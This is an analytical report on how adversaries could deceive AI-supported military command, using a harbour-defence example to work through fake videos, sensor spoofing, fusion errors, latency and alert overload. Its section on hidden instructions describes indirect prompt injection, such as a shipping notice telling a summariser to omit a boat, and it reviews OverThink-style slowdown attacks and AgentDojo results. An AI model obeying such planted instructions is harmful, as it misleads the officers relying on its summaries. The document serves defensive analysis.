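During the Israel–Iran fighting of June 2025, BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, found that the three most-viewed fake videos of the conflict had over 100 million views combined. Some of the false material was shared as evidence that Iran had shot down American-built F-35 fighters. A system that counted aircraft losses from public posts could have recorded several that never happened.

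View counts measure audience size, not whether any intelligence service believed the videos. Public reporting also doesn't seem to include a case in which a synthetic image changed a military decision. Still, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026) reports an American special operations leader's warning that such deception makes a large conflict more likely.

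Before AI, forgery took skill and time. A generative model can now produce footage of the same fake event from ten camera angles, along with a forged order and eyewitness posts in three languages, so an analyst who looks for corroboration will find other forgeries that support the first.

### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives its user's request and the documents it reads as a single stream of text. It has learned to follow instructions, but it has no fully reliable way to distinguish the user's instructions from text in a document that looks like an instruction. An attacker can exploit this by placing a command in a web page, email or image that the model will process, a technique called indirect prompt injection.

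A document can give the model false information, but it can also contain a hidden instruction that changes the model's task. Suppose the harbour cell's software summarises shipping notices, and one notice contains an instruction to leave a certain boat out of the summary. Every statement in the summary may be true, and the watch officer has no reason to doubt it because nothing on the screen shows that the boat was left out.

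ExecutiveGov describes experiments in which such hidden commands made ChatGPT leak personal data from a user's Google Drive account and let researchers take over a smart-home system, but it gives no success rates. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured success rates in *AgentDojo*, a set of 97 office tasks, such as handling email and bank transfers, with 629 security tests. Attacks on the best-performing agents succeeded in fewer than 25 per cent of cases, and adding a separate program to detect injected commands cut this to 8 per cent. These figures are for 2024 models, and newer ones may be more or less resistant. Even 8 per cent would be a poor result for an agent that reads thousands of intercepted documents a day, since the enemy wrote many of them and can try again with almost no effort.

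No confirmed attack of this kind on a military system appears to be public. Hu and colleagues recommended limiting agents' permissions to defend against poisoned ones. Those limits would help here too, because an attacker cannot make an agent send an order if it can only write summaries. But they would not stop the model from leaving a sentence out of a summary.

### How fusion can make a deception stronger

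Fusion is meant to protect a command from a single false report, and it often does. But it can also make one false report seem almost certain if the software loses track of where its reports came from.

In the harbour example, suppose that experience puts the probability that an approaching boat is hostile at 1 per cent. It is easier to work in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. One per cent corresponds to odds of 1 to 99. Suppose also that three reports reach the system, each describing the boat as an attack craft, and that each report is ten times as likely to arrive if the boat is hostile as it is if the boat is harmless. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, then multiplies the odds by 10 for each independent report:

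(1/99) × 10 × 10 × 10 = 1000/99.

Odds of *a* to *b* convert back to a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*), which here is 1000/1099, or about 91 per cent.

Now suppose that all three reports repeat one source. An anonymous post names the boat, a commercial data service copies the post, and an intelligence summary cites the data service. Once the system has the post, the other two add nothing, because they would have arrived whether the post was true or false. The odds should rise only once:

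(1/99) × 10 = 10/99,

which gives 10/109, or about 9 per cent. The same three messages on the screen justify either a probable attack or a probable false alarm, and the difference lies entirely in their origins.

Real reports often fall between these cases. The intelligence summary might draw on both the post and a new photograph, so that the right factor is 2 instead of the 10 used for an independent report. Software cannot work out the right factor from the text of the three messages, even if they are carefully worded.

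Even 9 per cent is too high if the adversary wrote the post. The factor of 10 applies only if such a post is much less likely when the boat is harmless. An adversary who wants the cell to fire on a fishing boat can publish one at any time, so the post is about equally likely whether or not the boat is harmless. The factor should therefore be close to 1, which leaves the probability at about 1 per cent.

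Repetition can also hide an attack. If the boat's speed and course have already raised the probability of an attack to 50 per cent, one reassuring report that divides the odds by 10 lowers it to about 9 per cent. Three copies that the system mistakes for independent reports lower it to 0.1 per cent, and the boat may drop off the list that a human reviews.

### Bresnick and Probasco on mixed data

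The more feeds a system combines, the harder it is to distinguish their origins. Sam Bresnick and Emelia Probasco, who also co-wrote *Beyond Targeting*, examine the consequences in the Lawfare article *The Data Is the Target* (2026). Like Kunertova, they expect adversaries to attack the data and infrastructure behind AI-supported decisions.

Bresnick and Probasco argue that militaries have reason to mix their own sensor and intelligence reports with commercial and open-source material, because decision-support systems generally work better with more data. Each addition makes the system more useful but also more exposed to false material, which AI makes easy to produce. They cite the near-boarding of a Chinese merchant ship by US forces as an example of the risk in combining such sources, though an honest error is enough to explain such an episode.

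Maven already mixes data in this way. The Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, lists data brokers and social media among Maven's sources. An earlier paper, *Mind the Gap* (2024), objected that such mixing also lets commercial models trained on personal data connect private citizens to military target lists.

Bresnick and Probasco's most distinctive warning is that corrupting a shared data source could cause economic losses, harm to civilians and escalation. An intelligence service may intend only to fool an enemy's targeting system, but shippers, banks, insurers and rescue services may rely on the same source.

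Cases from satellite navigation show that this kind of harm is real, although nobody has linked them to an attack on military AI. The MSC Antonia was stuck for more than five weeks. Gaur's *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns* cites estimates from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, that spoofing in civil aviation rose by 500 per cent between January and August 2024. It adds that aid workers and emergency services can no longer depend on their navigation in some conflict zones. Newsinfo.ru's *Суда внезапно оказались под подозрением* relays an account from the head of the data company Privateer, who said that a tanker's bank transactions were frozen for 45 days because spoofing had moved its recorded position from Fujairah to an Iranian island. This is one company's anecdote, but the mechanism is plausible because banks that screen for sanctions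 use the same tracks as navies.

An extra data feed gives an attacker another way in, but it may also give the defender another way to detect false data. Three commercial services that all resell AIS positions add entry points without adding an independent check. A commercial radar satellite adds both, because it detects a ship by its echo regardless of what the ship broadcasts. The case against mixing data is therefore strong where the new data share an origin with the old, and weaker where they don't.

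### Cross-checking sensors that fail in different ways

The usual defence against deception is to compare sources that a single trick cannot fool at once. Arif recommends relying on independent kinds of sensor, so that an attack on one channel does not disable the whole system. In the harbour, the coastal radar measures where an echo comes from, regardless of the position the boat broadcasts. If the two positions differ by several kilometres, one of them is wrong.

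A fusion program has to test for that disagreement explicitly, because the standard way of combining measurements can favour the false one. It weights each sensor by 1/*σ*², where *σ* is the sensor's typical error. With illustrative errors of 100 m for radar and 10 m for AIS, AIS gets about 99 per cent of the weight. That is sensible when the broadcast position is genuine, but if a spoofer moves it by 3 km, the combined estimate moves by 2.97 km.

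The remedy is to compare the gap between the two sensors with the gap that their normal errors would produce:

√(100² + 10²) ≈ 100 m.

A difference of 3 km is about 30 times the normal error, so the program should stop averaging, reduce the weight of the suspect source and alert the operators. With only two sensors, it cannot tell which is at fault, but the cell's cameras could resolve this. A cautious spoofer could still shift the position by 200 m without triggering an alarm set at three times the normal error, and that shift might be enough to swap the identities of two boats travelling side by side.

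Published tests of cross-checking measure false alarms better than missed attacks. Raymaker and colleagues ran their method on traffic in 22 of the world's busiest ports, none with reported spoofing. It flagged less than 0.1 per cent of vessels in the median port and no more than 1 per cent in any port. Nobody knows what share of real spoofing it catches, because there is no independent record of the ships' true positions. By design, it misses displacements under 5 km, episodes shorter than 30 minutes and interference with a single ship. When the researchers varied its settings, the detected zones that disappeared mostly had 12 vessels or fewer.

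Those limits are reasonable for mapping spoofing around the world, but they would rule the method out for the harbour cell, because the boat is about 18.5 km away and will arrive in 20 minutes, before even one 30-minute window has filled. Other checks are faster. A test for physically impossible speeds would immediately flag Pole Star Global's tanker at 102 knots, and MarineTraffic needed only headings and nearby traffic to identify the false lines towards Hormuz. However, both cases involved crude errors, perhaps because nobody was trying to make the tracks convincing.

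Cross-checking sensors against each other fails when an attacker can deceive several of them in the same way. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, using self-driving software that combined a camera with a laser scanner on the assumption that an attacker could not easily fool both. The researchers, who knew how the software worked, computed shapes for ordinary-looking roadside objects that neither sensor would register. The attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, and in simulation the car hit the object in every run. No comparable figures seem to be public for military systems that combine sensor data.

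The arithmetic behind this failure resembles the double counting of reports. If each of the harbour cell's three sensors misreads a boat one time in ten, and their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong together one time in a thousand. An enemy crew removes that independence by riding in a real fishing boat, broadcasting a fishing boat's identity and keeping to its usual speed. The three sensors then agree because they are all observing the same disguise, and the chance that they are all wrong depends on how good the disguise is.

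Giving less weight to a source that disagrees with the others can help an attacker. If the broadcast and the camera both indicate a fishing boat, and the radar alone picks up a second, smaller craft behind it, a rule that favors the majority will discard the only correct report. A safer rule would be to keep the disagreement on the screen and send someone to look, if the boat is still far enough away.

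## How can an adversary exploit the timing of decisions?

Sending someone to look takes minutes, and the harbour cell has few to spare. An adversary can exploit this by delaying the cell until a correct decision comes too late, or by rushing the cell into carrying out a wrong decision that no one has checked. The evidence for delay is stronger, and comes from jamming in war and from laboratory attacks that lengthen models' computing time. The evidence for rushing comes mostly from older tactics against human crews.

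### The latency budget

In the harbour, sensing and transmission take 2 minutes, machine processing takes 1, human review 5, authorisation 6 and action 4. Decision latency is the sum:

*L* = 2 + 1 + 5 + 6 + 4 = 18 minutes.

Slack, *S*, is the part of the decision window that remains:

*S* = *W* − *L* = 20 − 18 = 2 minutes.

Engineers use the same measure for a single computation. In their survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) define slack as the deadline minus the finishing time and recommend that researchers report it along with any slowdown they achieve.

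A 3-minute delay at any stage raises *L* to 21 minutes and lowers the slack to −1, so the boat arrives a minute before the response takes effect. If the delay is in transmission rather than in the watch officer's decision, the cell also works from an older picture. At 30 knots the boat covers half a nautical mile a minute, so a position 3 minutes old is wrong by 1.5 nautical miles, or about 2.8 km, and a patrol craft sent there would not find the boat.

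The budget also shows how large a slowdown has to be. Multiplying the duration *t* of one stage by a factor *a* adds (*a* − 1)*t*, so the response is late only if

(*a* − 1)*t* > *S*.

An attack that slows all the machine processing, which normally takes 1 minute, has to make it take more than 3 times as long. If the attack slows only a model that runs for 10 seconds of that minute, it has to make the model take more than 13 times as long.

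### Age of information

Age of information measures how old the latest received update is. If the sensor produced that update at time *u*, its age at time *t* is

Δ(*t*) = *t* − *u*.

Unlike transmission delay, the age of the latest data keeps growing until newer data arrives. Suppose a radar sends a position every minute and each message takes 2 minutes to reach the cell. The age is 2 minutes when a message arrives, climbs to 3 just before the next one, and averages 2.5. If one message goes missing, the age climbs to 4.

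A partly degraded link can age the picture far more than its loss of capacity suggests, because updates wait behind one another. In 2012 the engineers Sanjit Kaul, Roy Yates and Marco Gruteser worked out the average age for a simple queue, in which updates occur at random and leave in order. If sending one takes *m* seconds on average and the link is busy for a fraction *ρ* of the time, the average age is

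*m* × (1 + 1/*ρ* + *ρ*²/(1 − *ρ*)).

With *m* = 10 seconds and *ρ* = 0.45, the average age is 36 seconds. Jamming that halves the link's capacity doubles *m* to 20 seconds and *ρ* to 0.9, which raises the average age to 204 seconds. The boat's position is then wrong by about 1.7 nautical miles, even though the link still works and every message eventually arrives. The usual remedy is to send the newest position first and discard older ones still waiting.

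Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) make a similar point about whole headquarters in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*. They argue that an assessment can lose its relevance before anyone carries out the decision based on it, so a command has to keep in step with events as well as move quickly. They don't measure this, but age of information would be one way to do so.

### Jammed links and false clocks

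Jamming is the best documented way of delaying an enemy's decisions in war. Russian and Ukrainian forces jam each other's drones so heavily that both now control some of them through long optical fibres, which radio jamming cannot affect. Cyberattacks can also cut links. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a cyberattack disabled tens of thousands of modems on the KA-SAT satellite network. The US State Department attributed it to Russia and said the aim was to disrupt Ukrainian command and control. These cases do not show how many decisions came too late, because armies rarely publish such figures.

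An adversary can also exploit timing more subtly by falsifying clocks. Many systems timestamp their data using satellite navigation receivers, which supply time as well as position. If spoofing sets a remote radar's clock 3 minutes fast, a 3-minute-old position looks new when it arrives, and the cell has no reason to correct for the boat's movement. If the clock is 3 minutes slow, new data look old, and fusion software may discard them or project the boat 1.5 nautical miles too far along its course.

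Spoofing has disrupted clocks outside the laboratory. In 2024 Ken Munro, founder of the security firm Pen Test Partners, described an airliner whose clocks had jumped forward by years, which cut off its encrypted communications and grounded it for weeks. He did not name the airline. Such incidents suggest that false time could also mislead a military AI system, but this remains an inference. A jump of 3 minutes would be detectable if the software compared satellite time with an accurate local clock that runs independently of satellites.

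### Inputs that make a model compute longer

Some models do more computation on certain inputs than on others, and an attacker can look for inputs that require a lot of it. In their survey, Gu and colleagues contrast this with ordinary flooding, in which the attacker sends many requests. This attack may need only one input of normal size, so a filter that counts requests doesn't stop it. The model's answer may also stay correct, in which case a monitor that checks only accuracy raises no alarm.

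The idea dates from 2020, when Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced "sponge examples", inputs designed to make a model use more energy and time. According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), these inputs slowed language models about 30-fold, and one raised the response time of a commercial translation service from about a millisecond to several seconds. Sponge images were much less effective. The survey cites a later study that could not reproduce the original results on image classifiers and found at most about 3 per cent more energy use. This work is now mainly of historical interest because the models and services it tested are long out of date.

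Object detectors offered a better target. Many propose a large number of overlapping boxes and then compare them with one another to remove duplicates, a step called non-maximum suppression. The number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes. In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) computed a pattern that can be added to any image to fill it with phantom boxes while the detector still finds the real objects.

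The survey describes an attack called Groundswell that increased the boxes from 101 to about 19,000 and the processing time per image from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. The extra 26 milliseconds is negligible in a 20-minute window, but the delay can accumulate. A camera that takes 30 images a second delivers one every 33.3 milliseconds. If the software processes every image in order at 41.4 milliseconds each, it falls further behind, and after 10 minutes it is working on an image almost 2 minutes old, a delay that uses up nearly all of the harbour cell's slack. Software that skips to the newest image avoids this. The aggressive version of Groundswell would also be easy to notice, because the detector then found only 18 per cent of the objects it had found before. With a stealthier version, the detector still found 64 per cent of the objects, but processing took only 24 milliseconds per image,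 fast enough to keep up with the camera.

The survey reports an independent re-test by Monteuuis and colleagues that casts further doubt on these attacks. The researchers tried four of the attacks on 15 detectors and seven kinds of hardware. A pattern made for one version or size of detector failed on the others, and the universal patterns stopped working when the researchers changed the set of images. They concluded from separate timing tests that no attack could produce enough boxes to exceed even a 100-millisecond budget when a graphics processor removes the duplicates. An enemy would therefore need to know exactly which detector the cell runs and how its owners have configured it.

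Newer detectors omit the duplicate-removal step, so attackers can no longer exploit it, but they can still slow the tracker. A tracker has to match each detection to an object it is already following, and more detections mean more matching. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TrackFlood*, using footage of real streets and a small computer of the kind that robots and vehicles carry. With changes to the image too slight to see, a common tracker and its detector together ran 1.09 to 1.47 times slower but met every 33-millisecond deadline. Severe delay occurred only in a stress test with changes four times as large, where they ran up to 13.54 times slower and missed every deadline. The attack assumed full knowledge of the detector and direct access to the digital image.

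Some tests have delayed systems without altering the digital image. The survey describes one in which projected patterns delayed a driving system's perception by 2.5 seconds on average and led to collisions in 97 per cent of simulated runs. In another, on a real vehicle testbed, false data sent between cooperating vehicles slowed the fusion of their sensor reports more than 90-fold, to over 3 seconds per image. The fusion attack is the closest to military command, where units also share what their sensors detect. A three-second delay could be fatal to a ship defending itself against a missile, though it would be harmless in the harbour.

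### Slowing down a reasoning model

Reasoning models generate intermediate text before they answer, and more text takes longer. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) hid demanding but harmless puzzles in documents that a model would consult. The attack uses the same route as prompt injection, but the attacker does not try to change the answer. In a later version of the paper, which covers nine models, the largest increases in reasoning tokens were 13-fold on a set of general questions, 46-fold on questions about short passages and 12-fold on multi-step puzzles. Accuracy changed little in most tests.

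The ratios make the results look more varied than they are. OpenAI's o1 model went from 570 to 7,150 tokens on the general questions and from 160 to 7,440 on the short passages, so it generated a similar number of extra tokens in both. Kumar and colleagues counted tokens, not seconds. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, the extra text would take 132 to 146 seconds, more than the harbour cell's 2 minutes of slack. At 100 tokens a second, it would take 66 to 73 seconds, and the response would still be in time.

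The problem also affects newer models. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, produced about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. The researchers also attacked coding agents, which read files written by outsiders much as the Pentagon's agents would read intercepted material. The increase reached 12.7-fold for one agent in the detailed results (17-fold in the abstract), but only 2.8-fold for Claude Code. The finished programs still passed all their tests.

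In *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, Han, Wu and Chen (2026) inserted four distracting texts into 3,000 photographs of road scenes and asked three models that read both images and words what the vehicle should do. Each text slowed every model, and answers took 1.15 to 6.96 times as long, while arbitrary text had almost no effect. They then placed a printed sign less than 2 metres from a robot's camera in an office, in a test where nothing moved, and the models took 2.03 to 4.74 times as long. A sign on an attack boat would have to be legible from miles away, and even the largest slowdown, 6.96 times, would add only about a minute to a model that normally takes 10 seconds.

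The obvious defence is a time limit. Han and colleagues suggest that when a model nears its limit, the system should cut the answer short or switch to a smaller model. This keeps *L* within bounds, but it lets an attacker choose when the cell has to rely on its second-best answer. Similarly, in the *TrackFlood* tests, capping the tracker's workload restored most of its speed but also excluded some genuine detections, which in the harbour might include the boat. Documents can also be screened, but none of the three screening tools that Kumar and colleagues tried flagged the puzzles. Having another model reword the documents removed most of the slowdown, but it lowered accuracy from 60 per cent to between 40 and 50, and the rewording takes time.

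No confirmed attack on the computing time of a military model appears to be public.

### Saturation, feints and provoked responses

An adversary can force haste by leaving the defenders too little time to follow their own procedure, for example by saturating them with targets. In the harbour, everything apart from review and authorisation takes 7 minutes, which leaves 13 minutes for those two human stages. A single boat needs 11 minutes of review and authorisation. If twenty boats come at once and the cell judges them one after another, it has 39 seconds for each. The officer must then let most of them through or approve responses in batches.

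Saturation is a well-documented way to exhaust air defences. Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel in one night in April 2024, and Russia mixes cheap decoys into its drone attacks on Ukraine. It is reasonable to infer that an enemy could use the same method to make an AI-supported command skip its checks, but this depends on how people cope with a queue of items to review, which the next section examines.

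An adversary can also make the window seem shorter than it is. Suppose false data place the boat 3 nautical miles closer than its true position. The cell believes it has 14 minutes for an 18-minute procedure, so the crew will look for a stage to drop, even though they really have 2 minutes to spare. A feint, or sham attack, can have the same effect if the boat speeds towards the harbour and turns away at the last moment. The defenders may fire on a boat that was never going to attack, or they may learn to ignore such approaches before the real one. Feints are an old tactic, but their use to rush an AI-supported decision is again an inference.

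An adversary can provoke a response that commanders have authorised in advance, without deceiving anyone about time. Commanders grant this authority when there is too little time for any human procedure, as with ships' guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. An adversary who knows or guesses what triggers the response can set it off when it chooses, perhaps when a ferry is in the line of fire. In June 1982, Israel flew decoy drones over Lebanon's Bekaa Valley, which led Syrian missile crews to switch on their radars and fire. Israeli forces then destroyed most of the batteries. Software with a fixed trigger would probably be at least as predictable as those crews, who were following their own procedures.

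Communication delays can also lead to rushed decisions. In January 2020, Iranian air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. The Iranian general in charge of those forces said that the operator had mistaken the aircraft for a cruise missile, could not reach his commanders because his communications had failed, and had ten seconds to decide. Canada, which lost many citizens, called Iran's later report incomplete. If the general's account is right, this was an accident in which the operator, cut off from his commanders, fired without authorisation instead of waiting for it. An adversary could try to cause a similar error by jamming the communications of a crew whose rules allow it to fire when it cannot reach its commanders. A command can also rush its own target checking without enemy interference, as in the period before the strike on the Iranian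 town of Minab, which a later section examines.

### Is faster command an advantage?

The case for speed goes back to the US Air Force colonel John Boyd, who described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. All else being equal, the side that completes the cycle faster wins, because its opponent is always reacting to a situation that has already changed. Watson, in *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, argues that AI moves military advantage from firepower to the tempo of decisions. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, argues that commands should be designed so that people can exercise authority at machine speed, with the degree of direct control varying with the tempo and the risk of escalation. Neither work supports its argument with data.

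Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021) argue in *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control* that delegating decisions to AI can lead to a "fragility trap". A model learns from past or simulated wars, and the enemy will try something that appeared in neither. The model may then keep giving confident but wrong recommendations too fast for anyone to step in. They compare this with the "flash crashes" in which automated trading made share prices collapse. The analogy understates the danger in one respect, because a missile strike can't be reversed the way an exchange can cancel trades after a crash. It may also overstate the danger, since trading programs react to one another constantly, while most military AI still proposes options to a human.

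The slack calculation helps to separate these claims. The table applies several changes to the harbour cell, with the window still at 20 minutes.

| Change | *L* (minutes) | Slack (minutes) | In time after a 3-minute delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 2 | No |
| Machine processing ten times faster | 17.1 | 2.9 | No |
| Sensing, processing and action twice as fast | 14.5 | 5.5 | Yes |
| Authorisation given in advance | 12 | 8 | Yes |
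| No review or authorisation | 7 | 13 | Yes |

Faster processing alone achieves little here because processing was never the slow part. Large gains come from removing people, which is also where the case for speed is weakest. Authorising action in advance protects the cell against delay but exposes it to provocation. Annett's proposal has the same problem. Nobody can study a target in a second, so authority at machine speed has to consist largely of rules that people wrote earlier, and an enemy can learn to trigger those rules. Murray and colleagues, who include Annett, propose something closer to the third row. Under their proposal, machines would observe, interpret and act at their own pace within limits that people set, but a human would still make the decision.

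Besides helping the cell meet its deadline, a faster decision leaves time for a second attempt. With a latency of 18 minutes, the cell's response takes effect when the boat is 1 nautical mile away, which is too late to try again. With a latency of 7 minutes, the boat is still 6.5 nautical miles away, and the cell has time to repeat the procedure if the first response fails. If someone were available to do so, the cell could also use that time to check its first judgement.

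The gain lasts only while the command keeps the extra time in reserve. Suppose the port comes to rely on its 7-minute procedure and lets boats come within 4 nautical miles before the cell reacts. The window shrinks to 8 minutes and the slack to 1. The cell is then easier to defeat by delay than it was at the start, and no human is left to notice an error. Lack of slack makes a system fragile, and a fast system can have as little slack as a slow one.

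Slack does not measure whether a decision is right. A check is worth dropping only if

*p*₁*C*₁ > *p*₂*C*₂,

where *p*₁ is the probability that the check makes an otherwise timely response too late, *C*₁ is the cost of being late, *p*₂ is the probability that the check would stop a wrong action, and *C*₂ is the cost of that action. While the harbour cell has 2 minutes of slack, *p*₁ is close to zero, and dropping the review would gain almost nothing. If a missile is one minute away, a 5-minute review makes *p*₁ equal to 1. Simpson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They would accept full machine control against incoming hypersonic missiles, since doing nothing would be catastrophic, but they want more context and less speed when a commander approves a hypersonic attack.

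Watson accepts much of this. She imagines a crisis in the Western Pacific in which software detects unusual fleet movements and, within minutes, recommends responses to political leaders while the other side's intentions are still uncertain. Leaders who believe that waiting could be fatal may strike first, even if neither side wanted war. She concludes that commands must control their own speed. Mandatory holds, discussed later under staged authority, are one way to do this. The scenario is hypothetical, but it shows a weakness in any calculation of slack. Distance and speed determine the window in the harbour example, but in a political crisis *W* is largely an estimate of what the other side will do and when, and a frightened government may set it far too low.

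Published figures are not enough to determine how much slack real commands have. Maven's reported speed gains concern *L*, but the Pentagon has not said how long the targets remained open to attack, or how much of the time still needed is taken by machines and how much by people.

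## How can operators be overloaded or led to trust too much?

Kunertova considers operators the weakest point of an AI-supported command, and they can fail in two opposite ways. If a system raises too many false alarms, operators stop paying attention to its alarms (alert fatigue). If it is usually right, they may approve whatever it proposes, even when other evidence contradicts it (automation bias). An adversary can cause alert fatigue by setting off alarms on purpose, and can exploit automation bias by leaving the system alone until a single deception is worth attempting. The evidence comes from accidents, experiments on volunteers and mathematical models. There appears to be no public, confirmed case of an adversary using either method against a military AI system.

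Alert fatigue is much older than AI. In the spring of 1973, Israel put its forces on a costly alert because of Egyptian military activity, and no attack came. In October, Israeli intelligence thought a similar build-up was an exercise until hours before Egypt and Syria attacked. Whether or not Egypt meant the earlier activity as a feint, it probably made the later build-up look harmless.

### Why most alerts are false

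Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the contacts that the harbour cell's system tracks is hostile. The system raises an alert for 95 per cent of hostile contacts and, by mistake, for 2 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 contacts, 100 are hostile, and the system flags 95 of them. It also flags 2 per cent of the other 99,900, which is 1,998. The share of alerts that are real is therefore

95/(95 + 1,998) ≈ 4.5 per cent.

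There are about 21 false alarms for every real one, because harmless contacts far outnumber hostile ones. Even if the system caught every hostile contact, the share of alerts that are real would rise only to 4.8 per cent. To make half of the alerts real, its designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

An operator who dismissed every alert unread would be right about 95 per cent of the time and would miss every attack. Telling operators to concentrate is therefore unlikely to cure alert fatigue, because most of the alerts they check turn out to be false alarms.

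A second check helps a great deal if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose the cell's cameras examine every contact the system has flagged, with the same detection and false-alarm rates as the system. They confirm about 90 of the 95 hostile contacts but only 40 of the 1,998 harmless ones. About 69 per cent of the remaining alerts are then real, but five more attacks are missed. The benefit largely disappears if one disguise, such as the enemy crew in a real fishing boat, deceives both checks.

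Figures from other fields suggest that large numbers of false alarms are normal. Computer-security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67 per cent of them and considered 83 per cent false, according to Vectra AI data cited in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026). Vectra sells detection software, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious. The paper also cites hospital studies which found that between 85 and 99.4 per cent of clinical alarms were invalid. No comparable figure for Maven or any other military decision-support system appears to be public.

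### How a queue delays review

Even an operator who takes every alert seriously can fall behind. Suppose one reviewer can clear 60 alerts an hour and receives 48. She is busy only 80 per cent of the time, but alerts sometimes arrive close together and some take much longer than a minute, so a queue forms. The average time from an alert's arrival to its clearance is

*T* = 1/(*μ* − *λ*),

where *μ* is the number of alerts she can clear in an hour and *λ* is the number that arrive. With 48 alerts an hour, *T* is 1/12 of an hour, or 5 minutes. Six more false alerts an hour raise *λ* to 54, and *T* doubles to 10 minutes. In the harbour cell, those 5 extra minutes would use up the 2 minutes of slack and make the response 3 minutes late.

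The formula assumes that alerts arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, which means they vary widely around their average. It also assumes that a single reviewer takes the alerts in order of arrival and never skips one. If alerts arrived exactly 75 seconds apart and each took exactly a minute, none would wait. The results are long-run averages, which can take hours to settle after the rate changes, so six extra alerts in a single hour would do less harm than six extra in every hour.

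| Situation | Average time from arrival to clearance |
|---|---|
| 48 alerts an hour, one reviewer | 5 minutes |
| 54 alerts an hour, one reviewer | 10 minutes |
| 57 alerts an hour, one reviewer | 20 minutes |
| 60 or more alerts an hour, one reviewer | Grows without limit |
| 54 alerts an hour, two reviewers | 1 minute 15 seconds |
| 54 alerts an hour, one reviewer who spends 10 seconds less on each | 3 minutes 20 seconds |

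An attacker needs very few decoys if the reviewer is already busy. Adding a second reviewer is the most effective remedy in the table, but it reverses some of the staff savings that led commands to adopt AI.

Skimming is free and works almost as well, so overload can lead to excessive trust. If the reviewer spends 50 seconds on each alert instead of 60, the average time to clear an alert, including the wait, falls from 10 minutes to 3 minutes 20 seconds. The easiest way to save those 10 seconds is to accept the system's label without looking closely at the video.

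### Informational denial of service

An ordinary denial-of-service attack sends a computer so many requests that it cannot answer the genuine ones. Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks*, describe an equivalent attack on people, in which the attacker triggers many decoy alerts that exhaust operators' attention and hide the real attack. Unlike phishing, which relies on people already being inattentive, this attack causes the inattention it exploits.

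Huang and Zhu built a model of an operator facing such a flood. Alerts arrive at random, and the operator needs an uninterrupted time *τ* to judge one. Whenever a new alert appears, she abandons the current one and turns to it. The probability that she has enough time for an alert is therefore the probability that no other arrives first:

*P* = e^(−*βτ*),

where *β* is the average number of alerts per minute. If judging an alert takes one minute and one arrives per minute, she finishes 37 per cent of them. At two per minute, she finishes 14 per cent. Only the product *βτ* matters, so an attacker gains as much from decoys that take twice as long to judge as from twice as many decoys.

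Huang and Zhu propose muting some alerts as a defence, for example by removing their sound or showing them in a pale colour. This helps only when the operator is badly overloaded. Suppose only every third alert stands out. The operator then finishes the one she is working on if fewer than three more arrive in the next minute. Using Huang and Zhu's formula with invented alert rates, muting raises the share of all alerts she finishes from 14 to 23 per cent at two alerts per minute, but lowers it from 37 to 31 per cent at one per minute.

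Whether muting is worthwhile also depends on the harm from leaving an alert unexamined. In Huang and Zhu's numerical case study, some muting lowered the overall risk when that harm was about as large as the benefit of a correct judgement. When the harm was much larger, the best policy was to look at as many alerts as possible, however briefly. A headquarters that fears a surprise attack is closer to the second situation, so the case for muting is weaker there.

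*RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021), a follow-up paper, describes software that learns when to mute alerts. In its example, an intruder at a nuclear power plant slowly changes the reactor's temperature while repeatedly entering wrong database passwords as a decoy, which sets off a stream of security alerts. Each time the operator started inspecting an alert, the software could mute up to three of the next ones, depending on the type of alert she was inspecting. This reduced the modelled losses from the attacks by 16 to 20 per cent. But when a decoy cost the attacker a tenth as much as a real attack, the benefit vanished once decoys made up more than 80 per cent of the total. False social media posts cost almost nothing, so an adversary could easily exceed that share.

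The "experiments" in both studies are simulations with no human participants. The simulated operators follow Huang and Zhu's assumptions, which are based partly on earlier psychological research. Real operators might finish an alert before turning to the next, as the reviewer in the queue does. The two papers explain how such an attack would work, but they can't be used to predict how many decoys a trained crew could withstand.

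### A submarine that estimates its crew's workload

Alerts take up only part of an operator's attention. Conklin and colleagues want software to account for everything else the operator is doing, using data that a submarine already records. Researchers usually measure cognitive load with brain, heart or eye sensors, which Conklin and colleagues consider impractical for a submarine crew on watch. Their example is the fire control technician, who tracks nearby vessels and helps plan the use of weapons. In their concept, the technician also monitors a cybersecurity display for a network of nearly a thousand devices.

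They propose simple rules for estimating the crew's workload instead. A torpedo in the water, operation at periscope depth, more than 15 tracked vessels or three manoeuvres within an hour would each indicate a high load. Running deep would indicate a low one. A separate estimate covers exposure to cyberattack, which rises when the boat's communications are active. Workload can be high while exposure is low, as when a crew is evading a torpedo with no outside link.

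The software would handle more of the low-value alerts itself when the load is high and show the technician only the most serious. It would interrupt her more readily when exposure is high. It could also pass doubtful cases to specialists on shore, but only while the boat has a connection.

Conklin and colleagues' central claim, that such data predict how well people review alerts, is untested. They call it a hypothesis and say the rules still need calibration against recorded data and human performance.

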